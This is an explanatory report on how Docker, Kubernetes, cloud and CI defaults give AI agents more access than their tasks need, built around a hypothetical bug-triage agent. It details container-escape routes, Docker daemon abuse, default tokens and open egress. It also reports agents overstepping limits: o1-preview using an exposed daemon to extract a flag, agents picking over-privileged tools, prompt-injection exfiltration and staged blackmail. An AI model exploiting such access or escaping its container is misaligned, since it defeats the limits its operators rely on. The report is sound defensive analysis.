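# Permissive infrastructure defaults and the access they give AI agents

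## What is a permissive default, and how does it add to what an agent can do?

A default is the setting that applies when the person deploying software does not choose one. A permissive default gives the software access it does not need for its task. Containers, cloud platforms and similar infrastructure ship with many permissive defaults. Ordinary programs leave most of this extra access unused because they follow their code. If the code never opens a file, it seldom matters that the program could.

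The surplus matters more with AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts in a loop through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an API (an interface that lets one program call another), with little or no human approval of each step. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Because the agent chooses its actions as it runs, nobody can list the files it will open by reading the code beforehand.

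An agent's intended access is what the person who deploys it believes it can reach and do. Its effective access is what it can actually reach and do, given every setting and credential in its environment. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) formally defines a nearly identical concept, "effective authority", as the set of operations, each paired with a resource, that the agent can cause the deployment to perform at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. This includes actions the agent can trigger but not take itself. For example, if an agent may only label bug reports, but one of those labels starts a release job under another account, the agent can in effect start a release. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the related argument that each permission in such a chain may look harmless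 while the combination creates a risk that reviewing permissions one at a time misses.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a user who connects a coding assistant to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older, broad type of access token and asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code and its history). The job needs two read-only tools on that repository. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The user chose that token, but a permissive default can also give an agent more access than its task needs, without anyone choosing it.

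### One agent on four systems

Agents mostly run on infrastructure that engineers built for ordinary software. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine. Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. It picks a machine for each container, restarts those that fail and connects them to one another. The unit it runs is a pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address and an identity. Cloud IAM (identity and access management) decides which identity may perform which action on which resource, such as whether a program may read a particular store of files. A continuous integration (CI) system automatically builds, tests and often releases code when a repository changes.

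An agent that triages bug reports might read each new issue, compare it with earlier ones and post a comment for the maintainers. Its intended access is to read issues and post comments. This is an ordinary job for an agent. *Meet the Workflows* (2026), by GitHub Next, a research team at GitHub, calls issue triage the "hello world" of automated agentic workflows, after the traditional first exercise in programming. GitHub Next's version also applies labels. Its configuration gives the agent read permission for issues, a five-minute time limit and seven labels to choose from.

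Suppose a company runs its bug-triage agent on machines it rents from a cloud provider. When the issue arrives, the CI system starts a job in a container. Kubernetes puts the container in a pod on one of the machines, and the machine has an identity in the cloud's IAM system. The agent therefore runs on all four systems, and three of them may give it an ambient credential. This is a key or token that the environment supplies to any process running in it, without anyone giving it to the process for a task. The CI system issues a token for the repository. Kubernetes places a token in the pod for its service account, an identity for software instead of a person. The cloud machine may offer temporary credentials at its instance metadata service, an address inside the machine where software can look up facts about it. Whoever set up the triage agent probably thought about the repository token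 but may never have heard of the metadata service.

An agent's permissions can depend largely on the product used to run it, even when the model and its instructions are the same. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's packaged product for running agents in its CI system, entered public preview in June 2026. According to GitHub's documentation, it runs agents in firewalled containers with read-only tokens by default. A team can also start a coding agent directly inside a standard CI workflow, but GitHub warns that this "often grants these agents more permission than is required for a specific task".

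### Access as part of capability

What an agent can accomplish depends on the model's skill and on what its environment permits. A model that writes flawless database queries cannot read a customer table in a database it cannot reach, but the same model, unchanged, can read it once the database password is in its container. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) set aside capabilities and propensities, which they regard as poorly understood. They focus instead on where an organisation deploys a system, its permissions, and its "affordances" (the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its environment offers). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires providers to examine a model's affordances as a source of risk in addition to its capabilities, according to a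 summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, provides one of the few useful measurements on this topic. It reports on runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six allocations of computing resources on a Kubernetes cluster. The setup with the most resources scored six percentage points higher than the one with the least. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra mostly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, agents began to solve problems they had previously failed. Anthropic did not vary permissions, so the six points do not estimate how much a stray credential would add. A credential would probably add at least as much, because extra memory helps an agent with work it could already attempt, while a token can let it take a previously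 impossible action with a single request.

### Why the increase goes unnoticed

A permissive default gives an agent access without anyone in the organisation deciding to grant it, whereas somebody has to decide to adopt a more capable model. The access comes with the product, so a reviewer will find no record of anyone approving it.

The bug-triage agent reads issues and posts comments as expected, whether or not it can also reach an administrator's key for the company's cloud account. Parkinson and colleagues observe that excess authority persists because its holders never exercise most of it, and they collect figures that suggest how much there is. A 2023 Microsoft analysis found that identities across several clouds used 1% of their permissions. Koishybayev and colleagues found in 2022 that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. Both figures are old and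 describe ordinary software and users, so they are limited evidence about agents, but they give a sense of the surplus access that agents inherited when organisations began to run them on the same systems.

Most capability tests do not show how much a deployment environment adds to what an agent can do, because they run in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) treats the use of live services and platforms as a feature that distinguishes open-world evaluations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment results and real-world performance. Better benchmarks will not fix this. Terminal-Bench's developers now follow Anthropic's method of calibrating the time, processor and memory for each task so that these settings do not affect the scores. This is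 sensible for comparing models, but a deployer cannot use the resulting scores to judge the risks of the environment the agent will actually run in.

A more relevant test would vary the agent's access and watch what the agent does with it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends evaluating agents under changes in tools, models and resource access. A deployer is better placed to do this than a model developer, who never sees the deployer's cluster.

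### Defaults, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities

A system can be too open for several reasons, and the reason determines who has to act. A permissive default is the vendor's choice. For example, Kubernetes places a service-account token in a pod unless someone turns that off. A misconfiguration is a setting that someone chose or left wrongly. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can see all meeting data instead of only the requesting user's. A vulnerability is a flaw in the software itself. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes one called EchoLeak, in which specially written emails could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

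Vendors patch vulnerabilities, and a public catalogue gives each known one a number (EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711). Deployers correct misconfigurations once they find them. A permissive default can easily go unfixed by either, because the product works as designed, so the vendor has no bug to patch, and the deployer has done nothing that looks like an error. Permissive defaults and misconfigurations can overlap, since a team that knows about a default and leaves it in place has arguably misconfigured its system.

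The usual standard for judging a default is half a century old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them is fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. They credit the idea to a suggestion that E. Glaser made in 1965. One of their reasons is that in any large system the designers will think too little about some objects, and refusal is the safer outcome for whatever they overlooked. Another concerns how mistakes come to light. If a mechanism that grants access contains an error, it tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains. If a mechanism that lists exclusions contains an error, it tends to let someone through, and in normal use nobody may notice. (The Australian Signals Directorate also asks for "fail-safe"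 defaults, but in its section on deployment the term means that an agent should stop and consult a human when a situation is uncertain. That is a rule about behaviour and would leave an over-broad token where it was.)

Another of the eight principles is least privilege, under which each program and each person gets only the access that the task needs. In practice, organisations gave broader access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that they assigned permissions by role because nobody could set up a human employee's access afresh for every task. It argues that this reason doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text and software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. Parkinson and colleagues are less confident, because a general-purpose agent may discover new subgoals halfway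 through, and an estimate made in advance can turn out too narrow or too broad. Their objection is much stronger for a coding assistant that fixes a build and writes documentation on the same day than for the bug-triage agent, whose task is the same every day.

### How an agent comes to use access it does not need

An agent may use surplus access because it pursues its task too broadly, because somebody misleads it with prompt injection, or because it has bad aims of its own. NIST's notice groups the risks similarly, but it puts overreach and misaligned objectives in one class and adds a class for models with planted backdoors.

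An agent can overreach without any ill intent. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. The bug-triage agent might try to confirm a reported fault by querying the live customer database because a working password was there. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this tendency with a benchmark in which an agent can finish each task with a low-privilege tool but also has access to a more powerful one. According to Parkinson and colleagues' account of the results, 6 of 11 agents chose the over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, across 544 scenarios. The experiments were simulated, with a few interchangeable tools per task, so the rate in real deployments could be quite different.

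What an agent does after a failure may matter more than its overall rate of over-privileged choices. In a follow-up on eight models, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) labelled each tool with its level of privilege. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, about half. On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of higher-privilege tools until the agent had tried the standard ones. Errors are common in real infrastructure, and an agent that has just met one seems more likely to try whatever else is available.

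A prompt injection is text that an agent reads while working and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" when an attacker plants such text in data that an agent may take in. The bug-triage agent is badly exposed to this because its job is to read what strangers write. According to the AI Incident Database, an attacker reportedly got in through a real triage agent, belonging to the coding tool Cline, in an attack that ended in an unauthorised software release in February 2026. Defences that work on the model's input help only partly. Chhabra and colleagues cite attacks, adapted to the defence they targeted, that succeeded half the time against eight defences. Limits on access still apply after an agent has been deceived. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its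 user's private repositories and publish the contents. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this.

An agent with bad aims would deliberately look for surplus access, and might hide what it found. Much of the evidence for such behaviour comes from staged experiments. Chhabra and colleagues cite some in which Anthropic's researchers saw models resort to blackmail or corporate espionage to fulfil their goals. Testing is a weak safeguard because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, agents may behave differently under evaluation. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* therefore emphasises provisioning, because nobody can misuse a credential that does not exist in the system, however sophisticated the agent's reasoning. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the same view as a rule, "No grant, no effect".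 The rule protects the company with the bug-triage agent only if someone has also dealt with the credentials that the CI job, the pod and the cloud machine supply by default.

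## What can a process in a container do if nobody changes the settings?

The container is the closest of the four systems around the bug-triage agent. Docker Engine has a default setting for nearly everything a container may do. Docker released the current version, 29.10, in November 2026. Kubernetes has its own rules for some of these settings, including root and seccomp, so we assume for now that the company runs its agent in a plain Docker container on one machine.

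A container starts with a good deal of separation from the rest of the machine. Namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel, give it its own view of the machine. According to Docker, a process in one container cannot see or affect processes in another container or on the host. The container also has its own file system, which comes from an image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The agent cannot open the company's files on the host unless someone has shared a folder with the container. The remaining defaults determine how much the agent can do inside the container and how hard it would be to get out.

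### Root

According to Docker's *Running containers*, the process runs as root, the Linux administrator account, unless the image or the deployer names another user. Root can read, change or delete any ordinary file in the container, and it can install software. An agent that lacks a tool can therefore often download one, which is useful for a coding agent but more access than a bug-triage agent needs.

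File permissions inside the container also do little to restrain an agent running as root. If the company puts a file of rules in the container and marks it read-only, the agent can still overwrite it. A folder that Docker attaches as read-only is safer, because the kernel enforces that restriction even against root. However, in November 2026 Docker fixed a flaw that let a process make such a folder writable while someone copied files into the container.

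The container's root is much weaker than the host's, because Docker withholds many of the administrator's powers. But the two have the same user number, and Docker makes shared folders writable by default. If the deployer shares a folder from the host, the agent could therefore change files there that belong to the host's administrator.

### Capabilities

Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, so that a program can have one without having them all. Docker lists 41 of them and gives a container 14 by default.

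| Area | Capabilities kept by default | What they permit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER, FSETID, SETFCAP, MKNOD | Changing a file's owner, ignoring its permissions, acting as its owner, keeping or attaching special privileges on programs, creating device files |
| Identity | SETUID, SETGID, SETPCAP | Switching to another user or group, changing the capabilities of a process |
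| Processes | KILL, SYS_CHROOT | Sending signals to other users' processes, treating another folder as the top of the file system |
| Network | NET_BIND_SERVICE, NET_RAW | Listening on port numbers below 1024, building network packets by hand |
| Logging | AUDIT_WRITE | Adding records to the kernel's audit log |

Most of these powers apply to things already inside the container. KILL, for example, works only on processes visible from inside the container. The 27 that Docker withholds would let a process act on the whole machine, such as by loading code into the kernel (SYS_MODULE), setting the clock (SYS_TIME), reconfiguring the network (NET_ADMIN) or attaching file systems (part of SYS_ADMIN).

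Docker's default set of capabilities is more generous than its security documentation suggests. Docker describes the default there as dropping every capability "except those needed", but the set still lets a process build packets by hand, create device files and change file ownership, all of which Docker gives as examples of what a reduced set can rule out. (The permission to create device files is of little use by itself, because a container has no access to the host's devices.) The default has to work for a very wide range of images. The triage agent only sends web requests and reads the replies, so it could probably do its job without any of the 14 capabilities. Docker advises removing every capability that a process does not explicitly require.

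### System calls

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a kernel feature called seccomp (secure computing mode) restricts which ones a process may make. Docker's default seccomp profile is an allowlist, so the kernel refuses any call the profile does not name. Docker says the profile blocks around 44 calls, but its table of significant blocked calls now has 55 entries, some of which the profile blocks only in certain uses.

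The blocked calls include those that load kernel code, restart the machine, set its clock or attach file systems. Many of them also require a capability that the container lacks, so the profile is a second layer of protection. For some calls, it is the main protection. It blocks access to the kernel's store of keys, which Linux does not divide between containers. It also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers can exploit flaws in it to break out of the container.

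Docker calls its default seccomp profile "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility", and the profile allows nearly everything an ordinary program does. It protects the host's kernel from the container, but not the company's data from an agent that has a working credential. An agent that uses a stray cloud key makes the same system calls as one that posts a comment. Both open a connection, send data and read the answer, so seccomp cannot distinguish between them.

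### Network access

Docker doesn't block a container's outbound traffic (egress) by default. According to Docker's *Networking overview*, a new container joins a built-in network called the default bridge and has internet access if the host does. Containers on the default bridge can also reach one another without restriction, though only by IP address, not by name. If the company runs a test database in another container on the same machine and leaves both containers on the default bridge, the triage agent can connect to the database, but whether it can read anything depends on the database's password.

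Incoming traffic is much more restricted. Nobody outside the host can reach a program in the container until the deployer publishes a port, the numbered entry point at which the program listens. But unless the deployer specifies an address, Docker publishes the port on all of the host's network interfaces. The port is then reachable from outside even if the administrator has configured UFW, a common Linux firewall, to block it, because Docker manages its own firewall rules.

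Blocking incoming connections while allowing outgoing ones is reasonable for a web server, whose main danger is a stranger connecting to it. The triage agent's main danger is a prompt injection in an issue it reads. If one succeeds, the agent can use the open outgoing connection to send anything it has read to any address on the internet. Docker's "none" network isolates a container completely, but an agent that calls a model on a remote service needs a connection. It needs a filter that allows traffic only to approved destinations, which the default bridge doesn't provide.

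### Memory and processor time

A container can use as much memory and processor time as the host's kernel allows, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*. When memory runs short, Linux kills processes until it has freed enough, and killing the wrong one can crash the whole machine. Docker reduces this risk by making its own background program less likely to be killed than the containers. A shortage of processor time does less harm, because containers that compete for it get equal shares by default.

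An agent stuck in a loop will slow other processes on the same machine, and one that loads an enormous file may crash them as well as itself. Neither problem gives the agent access to anyone's data.

### The shared kernel

Containers share their host's kernel. Virtual machines each have their own, and a program called a hypervisor keeps the machines apart. ADMIN Magazine's *Dialing up security for Docker containers* explains that containers have no hypervisor and rely on namespaces in the host's kernel to keep them apart. A flaw in that kernel can therefore undo the separation for every container at once.

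In 2026, a Linux flaw known as Copy Fail let a process alter the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. The host and all its containers use the same copies, so an attacker in one container could affect the rest. According to Docker, the attack needed no privileges beyond those of a default container. The process only had to open a type of socket (a communication channel) that connects to the kernel's cryptographic functions, and Docker's default profiles allowed this.

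Docker first tried to fix this by blocking the socket in the seccomp profile, but programs could still open one in an older way. When Docker blocked that too, 32-bit programs stopped working. Docker then withdrew the second block and moved the rule into AppArmor and SELinux, two other Linux systems for restricting programs. A host may run only one of these, or neither. Docker told users that patching the kernel was "the real fix".

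A permissive default let processes in containers reach the Copy Fail vulnerability, but other breakouts do not depend on the defaults. In November 2025 Docker fixed three flaws in runc, the low-level program that starts containers, each of which allowed a full escape. Deployers could do little about those flaws except upgrade. The defaults also change between versions. Docker tightened the seccomp and AppArmor profiles again on 16 November 2026 to block several obsolete types of socket. A company that has not upgraded since the spring still has the looser profiles, regardless of what the current documentation lists.

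Docker concludes that containers are "quite secure" by default, especially when their processes do not run as root. In the same document, it warns that the default capabilities and shared folders "may provide incomplete isolation", alone or in combination with a kernel flaw. Both statements are fair, because the defaults make escape difficult for a process that has no new kernel flaw to exploit but do little to limit what it can reach over the network without escaping.

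### Stronger boundaries

Docker includes two ways to make a container escape less damaging, and both are off by default. User namespaces map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host. The process still appears to be root inside the container, but its user IDs "have no privileges on the host machine itself", according to Xygeni's *Container runs as root*. Rootless mode also runs Docker's background program as an ordinary user, so someone who takes over that program gets only that user's access.

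With either option, the container still uses the host's kernel. Copy Fail would probably have worked in both, since the attacker did not need to be root. Protection against such flaws requires something between the container and the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, supplies a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and passes only a narrow set of requests to the real kernel. However, it makes system calls slower, and some software does not run on it.

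Small virtual machines, such as those created by Amazon's Firecracker, give each workload its own complete kernel behind a hypervisor. An attacker who compromises that kernel still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach the host. These machines start faster and use less memory than ordinary virtual machines, but they use more memory than a plain container.

Docker lets the deployer choose a different runtime, the component that starts the container, so gVisor and some of the small virtual machines can be used without changing the image. Docker Desktop, the version for personal computers, already provides part of this protection because it runs containers inside a virtual machine. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel with one another, but they don't share the laptop's kernel. With the same image and settings, an agent may therefore face a stronger boundary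 on a developer's laptop than on the company's server.

A stronger boundary does not reduce what the agent can legitimately reach. Even in the smallest virtual machine, with its own kernel and no root account, the triage agent can use any token in its environment and send data to any address the network allows.

### Privileged mode and access to the daemon

Two common changes by the deployer remove most of the isolation that the default settings provide. Both solve everyday problems and can look like minor conveniences.

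Privileged mode gives a container all 41 capabilities and access to every device on the host. It also turns off the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles and the SELinux label. According to Docker, such a container can do almost everything the host can and is "not a securely sandboxed process". Docker keeps the mode for special cases such as running Docker inside a container, which teams often want for automated software builds. When a program needs one extra capability, Docker recommends granting only that one.

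The other choice is to give the container access to the Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers on request. An agent that builds and tests software may need this access to start containers of its own. The deployer can share the daemon's socket with the container or expose the daemon over the network.

Anyone the Docker daemon accepts requests from effectively controls the host. The daemon runs as root unless someone has chosen rootless mode. A client can ask it to create a container with any folder from the host inside, including the host's entire file system, and a process in that container can then change any file on the machine. An agent whose requests the daemon accepts has this access even if its own container has no capabilities and runs as an ordinary user, because the daemon does the work with its own rights.

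None of this involves a software flaw. Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon, and it has made accidental exposure harder. Early versions of the daemon listened at a network address on the local machine. It now uses a socket file with ordinary file permissions, and it refuses to start if someone tries to expose its interface over the network without encryption. Docker also warns that a firewall against other machines may not be enough, because containers on the host can sometimes still reach the interface.

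Weak isolation of this general kind is common in at least one class of agent product, open-source agents for security testing. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) found that in 10 of 12 popular agents of this type, an attacker who had deceived the agent could take over its operator's machine. Three of those 10 had no sandbox.

### The o1-preview episode

As early as 2024, a model used a reachable daemon to finish a task. OpenAI (2024) described the case that September in the system card (a published safety report) for its o1 models. It was testing a version of o1-preview without the final safety training on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag.

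One challenge required the model to exploit a flaw in software running in another container, but a bug in the test setup kept that container from starting. When the model could not connect, it suspected a DNS fault and scanned the network. It found the host's Docker daemon interface, which a misconfiguration had left open. It used the daemon to list the containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to work out why it had failed. It then had the daemon start a new copy of the container, set to print the flag, and read the flag in the copy's log.

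The model had limited hacking ability. The final version of o1-preview, which performed about as well as the one in this test, solved 7.3% of professional-level challenges and none at university level, with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. The model succeeded here because the daemon carries out such requests for any client it accepts, and a server administrator would have known how to make them.

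OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also saw elements of power seeking and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources. Troubleshooting describes the early steps well. Starting a copy of the challenge that reveals the answer is harder to describe that way, although the model had no other way left to complete its task.

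According to OpenAI, its test setup remained secure despite the misconfiguration, and its security did not depend on the boundary between container and host or on the virtual machine around them. The model therefore did not escape from OpenAI's systems. The company with the bug-triage agent has no such additional protection if it relies on a single container on a single machine. If its agent could reach the daemon, it would have access to every file on the host, including any credentials stored in those files.

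## What does Kubernetes give a pod by default?

Suppose the company moves its bug-triage agent from a single Docker machine to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines (nodes) that Kubernetes manages together. The team writes a specification that names the image and leaves out every security setting. The pod gets a token for the cluster's API and can connect to every other pod and usually to the internet. It also gets whatever system-call filter the node applies, which may be none. If the team later adds a dangerous setting such as privileged mode, no default policy stops it.

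These defaults change slowly. Version 1.37, the current one, came out on 26 August 2026, and 1.38 is due on 16 December (Last Week in Kubernetes Development newsletter, *Week Ending November 29, 2026*, 2026). *Kubernetes 1.37* (Jimenez Cerrada, 2026) highlights 19 changes that affect security, none of which alters what a pod gets from a minimal specification.

### The service-account token

Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, areas that often belong to one team or application. (They are unrelated to the Linux namespaces that separate containers.) Every namespace has a service account called "default". According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, a pod runs under that account unless its specification names another, and Kubernetes places the account's token inside the pod. The pod can present the token to the API server, the program through which people and software read and change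 the cluster.

On a cluster with standard role-based access control (RBAC), the default account's token by itself permits only API discovery, which means listing the kinds of object the API offers. The triage agent could learn that the cluster supports pods and secrets (objects that hold passwords and keys), but it could not list the pods or read the secrets.

Kubernetes has also made a token less useful to someone who copies it out of the cluster. Before version 1.22, it gave each pod a permanent token. It now issues a short-lived one and revokes it 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. The kubelet, the program that manages pods on each node, requests a replacement once a token has used 80% of its lifetime or is 24 hours old. Short-lived tokens do not restrain an agent inside the pod, because the agent can always read the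 latest one.

Administrators can still create tokens that never expire, although Kubernetes advises against it. Old credentials are a practical problem. McDaniel (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* that researchers at the security company GitGuardian reached 44 active clusters through leaked secrets, and that 30% had been exposed for more than two years.

A pod that never calls the API server doesn't need a token. The deployer can leave it out by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false on the service account or the pod. If the two settings disagree, the pod's setting takes precedence, so an administrator who turns the token off for an account cannot be sure that every pod using the account runs without one. Deleting the default account does not help, because Kubernetes recreates it. The triage agent works with issues on GitHub and has no reason to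 call the cluster's API, so the company could remove its token without losing anything.

### Roles and bindings

Under RBAC, a role is a list of permitted actions on kinds of object, and a binding gives that role to a user, a group or a service account. In an example from Kubernetes, a pod in a namespace called "dev" needs to see the jobs in another called "maintenance". An administrator creates a role that permits listing jobs, then creates a binding in "maintenance" that gives the role to the pod's service account. Pods that use the account can list the jobs in "maintenance" but cannot delete them or read anything else there.

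If the account in this example were the default account of "dev", every pod in "dev" that did not name its own account would also get the permission. If the triage agent were one of those pods, its token, which was nearly useless at deployment, would now work in a second namespace, even though the agent's specification had not changed. The pods would get the permissions of a broader role in the same way. The main danger of the default token is therefore that someone will later bind a role to its account, which a security review of the agent on the day it is deployed cannot detect.

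A binding can also name one of Kubernetes' built-in groups. The group `system:authenticated` contains everyone who presents valid credentials, including every pod with a token. Kubernetes assigns requests without credentials to the user `system:anonymous`, who belongs to the group `system:unauthenticated`. In *Guarding the gates*, McCune and Savla (2026) analysed the RBAC bindings of more than 65,000 clusters for the monitoring company Datadog, looking for dangerous permissions granted to these three identities. The triage agent could use such permissions wherever it ran in the cluster. It could use a role bound to the anonymous user even if the team had removed its token, as long as the API server accepted anonymous requests.

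Administrators may grant such permissions because they misunderstand whom a group includes. On Google's managed Kubernetes service, `system:authenticated` includes anyone with a Google account, even people outside the organisation. Dark Reading's *Google Kubernetes Clusters Suffer Widespread Exposure to External Attackers* reports that the security company Orca scanned the service in January 2024 and found 250,000 reachable clusters. About 1,300 of them were potentially open to attack through roles bound to that group. Google made improvements in response, but Orca pointed out that administrators could still give the group many roles other than `cluster-admin`, the role with full control of the cluster.

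### Operators

Many of the broad roles in a cluster come with software that a team installs. One such program is an operator, which runs in the cluster and manages an application, for example by installing, backing up and repairing a database. It needs permissions for this work, and *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025), a research paper on operator security, explains that operators usually hold substantial permissions across namespaces.

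In September 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, published *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026), an audit of these permissions. The audit used a tool that reads the RBAC configuration of operators installed in a cluster or listed on OperatorHub, a public catalogue. The tool uses a language model to compare what each operator's documentation describes with what its permissions allow, and calculates a risk score from the difference. The audit found abandoned operators with excessive permissions still in the catalogue. It also found that developers frequently grant wildcard permissions, which cover every type of object or every action, so that installation goes smoothly.

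The risk score depends on how well the documentation describes the operator and how well the model interprets it. Incomplete documentation could make a necessary permission look excessive. The tool is therefore better suited to finding operators to review than to measuring how many are unsafe.

One such operator belonged to IBM's Turbonomic, a product for managing computing resources. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6389* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a Turbonomic component that could read every secret in the cluster. An attacker who took over the component or its service account could steal credentials and possibly gain full control of the cluster. The flaw affected versions 8.16.0 to 8.17.6 and scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

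Secrets hold the passwords and keys for other systems, so an account that can read every secret can access almost everything the company runs. Kubernetes presents their values in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Administrators can have Kubernetes encrypt the stored copies, which protects the secrets if a disk or backup is stolen. But the API server still returns readable values to any account with permission to read them, so encryption would not have limited the Turbonomic component's access.

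The Turbonomic case is unusual because a permission that came with the product received a vulnerability number, which identifies a specific problem for the vendor to fix and customers to track. Red Hat (2026) assigned another in August for search-v2-operator, whose role was equivalent to `cluster-admin`, including the power to impersonate other users and change the RBAC rules.

The triage agent does not hold an operator's permissions, but it can sometimes use them indirectly. *Breaking the Bulkhead* describes how attackers can forge requests to a badly written operator and have it act in namespaces that they cannot reach themselves. An agent that is only allowed to send such requests could in effect use the operator's role. A container escape is also more serious if a program with privileged credentials runs on the same node. An older review by Palo Alto Networks found that 62.5% of the Kubernetes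 platforms it examined placed such credentials on every node. In half of the platforms, one escape was enough to take over the cluster.

Yakim also argues that AI-driven operators will turn passive excess permissions into active threats. This is plausible, but the Turbonomic case is weak evidence for it, because the danger there came from an outside attacker taking over the component, not from a model using its access on its own initiative.

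### Official installation charts

Teams often install software on Kubernetes with a Helm chart, a package that defines an application's pods, service accounts, roles and network settings. Anyone who installs the chart unchanged accepts all of its author's choices. In May 2026, Microsoft described several AI applications with insecure default settings.

The worst was Mage AI, an open-source platform for building data and AI pipelines. Its official chart put the application on the public internet without a login. Visitors could run shell commands from the web page through a service account that had almost complete control of the cluster. Microsoft saw attackers exploit this in real deployments. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI turned authentication on by default. This keeps strangers out, but anyone who gets past the login, or an agent that runs inside the application, can still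 use all of the service account's permissions.

Microsoft also examined kagent, an open-source framework for running AI agents on Kubernetes. Its official chart includes an agent that helps with cluster operations and can deploy a privileged pod on request. The chart does not expose kagent to the internet, but it does not require a login either. Microsoft is concerned that an administrator might expose it publicly, which would let anyone give the agent instructions or extract the keys for the AI services it uses. AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building groups of agents, also has no login by default and is not on the public internet unless someone exposes it.

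Keeping kagent off the internet does not protect it from other pods in the cluster. If the company ran kagent in the same cluster as the triage agent with default settings, the triage agent could probably connect to it and send requests to its cluster agent. A prompt injection in a bug report could then reach an agent with far greater permissions, even though the triage agent's own token allowed almost nothing.

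Microsoft calls all of these cases "exploitable misconfigurations", which it defines as users' configuration choices. That is misleading for Mage AI, because users who followed the official installation got the dangerous setup without choosing it. The distinction affects the remedy, since a warning might have protected only the users who read it, while the change to the chart protects everyone who installs it from now on.

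Missing logins are also common among the tools that agents connect to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to offer tools and data to AI agents. According to data from Microsoft's cloud security product, 15% of remote MCP servers let anyone reach sensitive internal data and functions. The exposed tools included ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories. MCP supports authorisation but does not enforce it, and badly built servers carry out requests with their own permissions instead of the user's. The 15% figure covers only environments visible to Microsoft's product, so the rate elsewhere could be different.

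### The network

By default, Kubernetes allows all connections into and out of a pod, according to its *Network Policies* documentation. On one Docker machine, the triage agent could reach the other containers on its bridge, but in a cluster it can reach pods on every node and in every namespace. Namespaces separate names and permissions but do not restrict traffic. Unless the surrounding network blocks it, the agent can also reach the internet and the metadata service of the cloud machine it runs on.

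Once a network policy that covers outgoing traffic applies to a pod, the pod can open only the connections that some policy permits. Policies add to one another, so a second policy can widen a pod's access but never narrow it. An administrator can therefore block all outgoing traffic from a namespace with one policy, then add others to permit the few connections each pod needs. The first policy also blocks DNS, which translates names such as github.com into addresses, so most pods need an exception for it.

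A network policy has no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that enforces it. Kubernetes accepts and stores the policy either way, so an administrator who sees it in the list could easily believe that it works. As of version 1.36, the network policy interface had no default policy that covered every namespace, so each new namespace started open unless the company used another product to close it. The interface also had no way to log blocked connections, which makes it harder to notice that an agent keeps trying to reach something it should not.

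The triage agent needs to reach GitHub and the service that runs its model. Standard network policies identify outside destinations by ranges of IP addresses, not by name, and those ranges can change. Even an accurate rule would let the agent connect to GitHub repositories unrelated to its job. To distinguish between repositories, the company would need a filter that inspects web requests, such as a proxy. The Kubernetes documentation suggests separate products for this.

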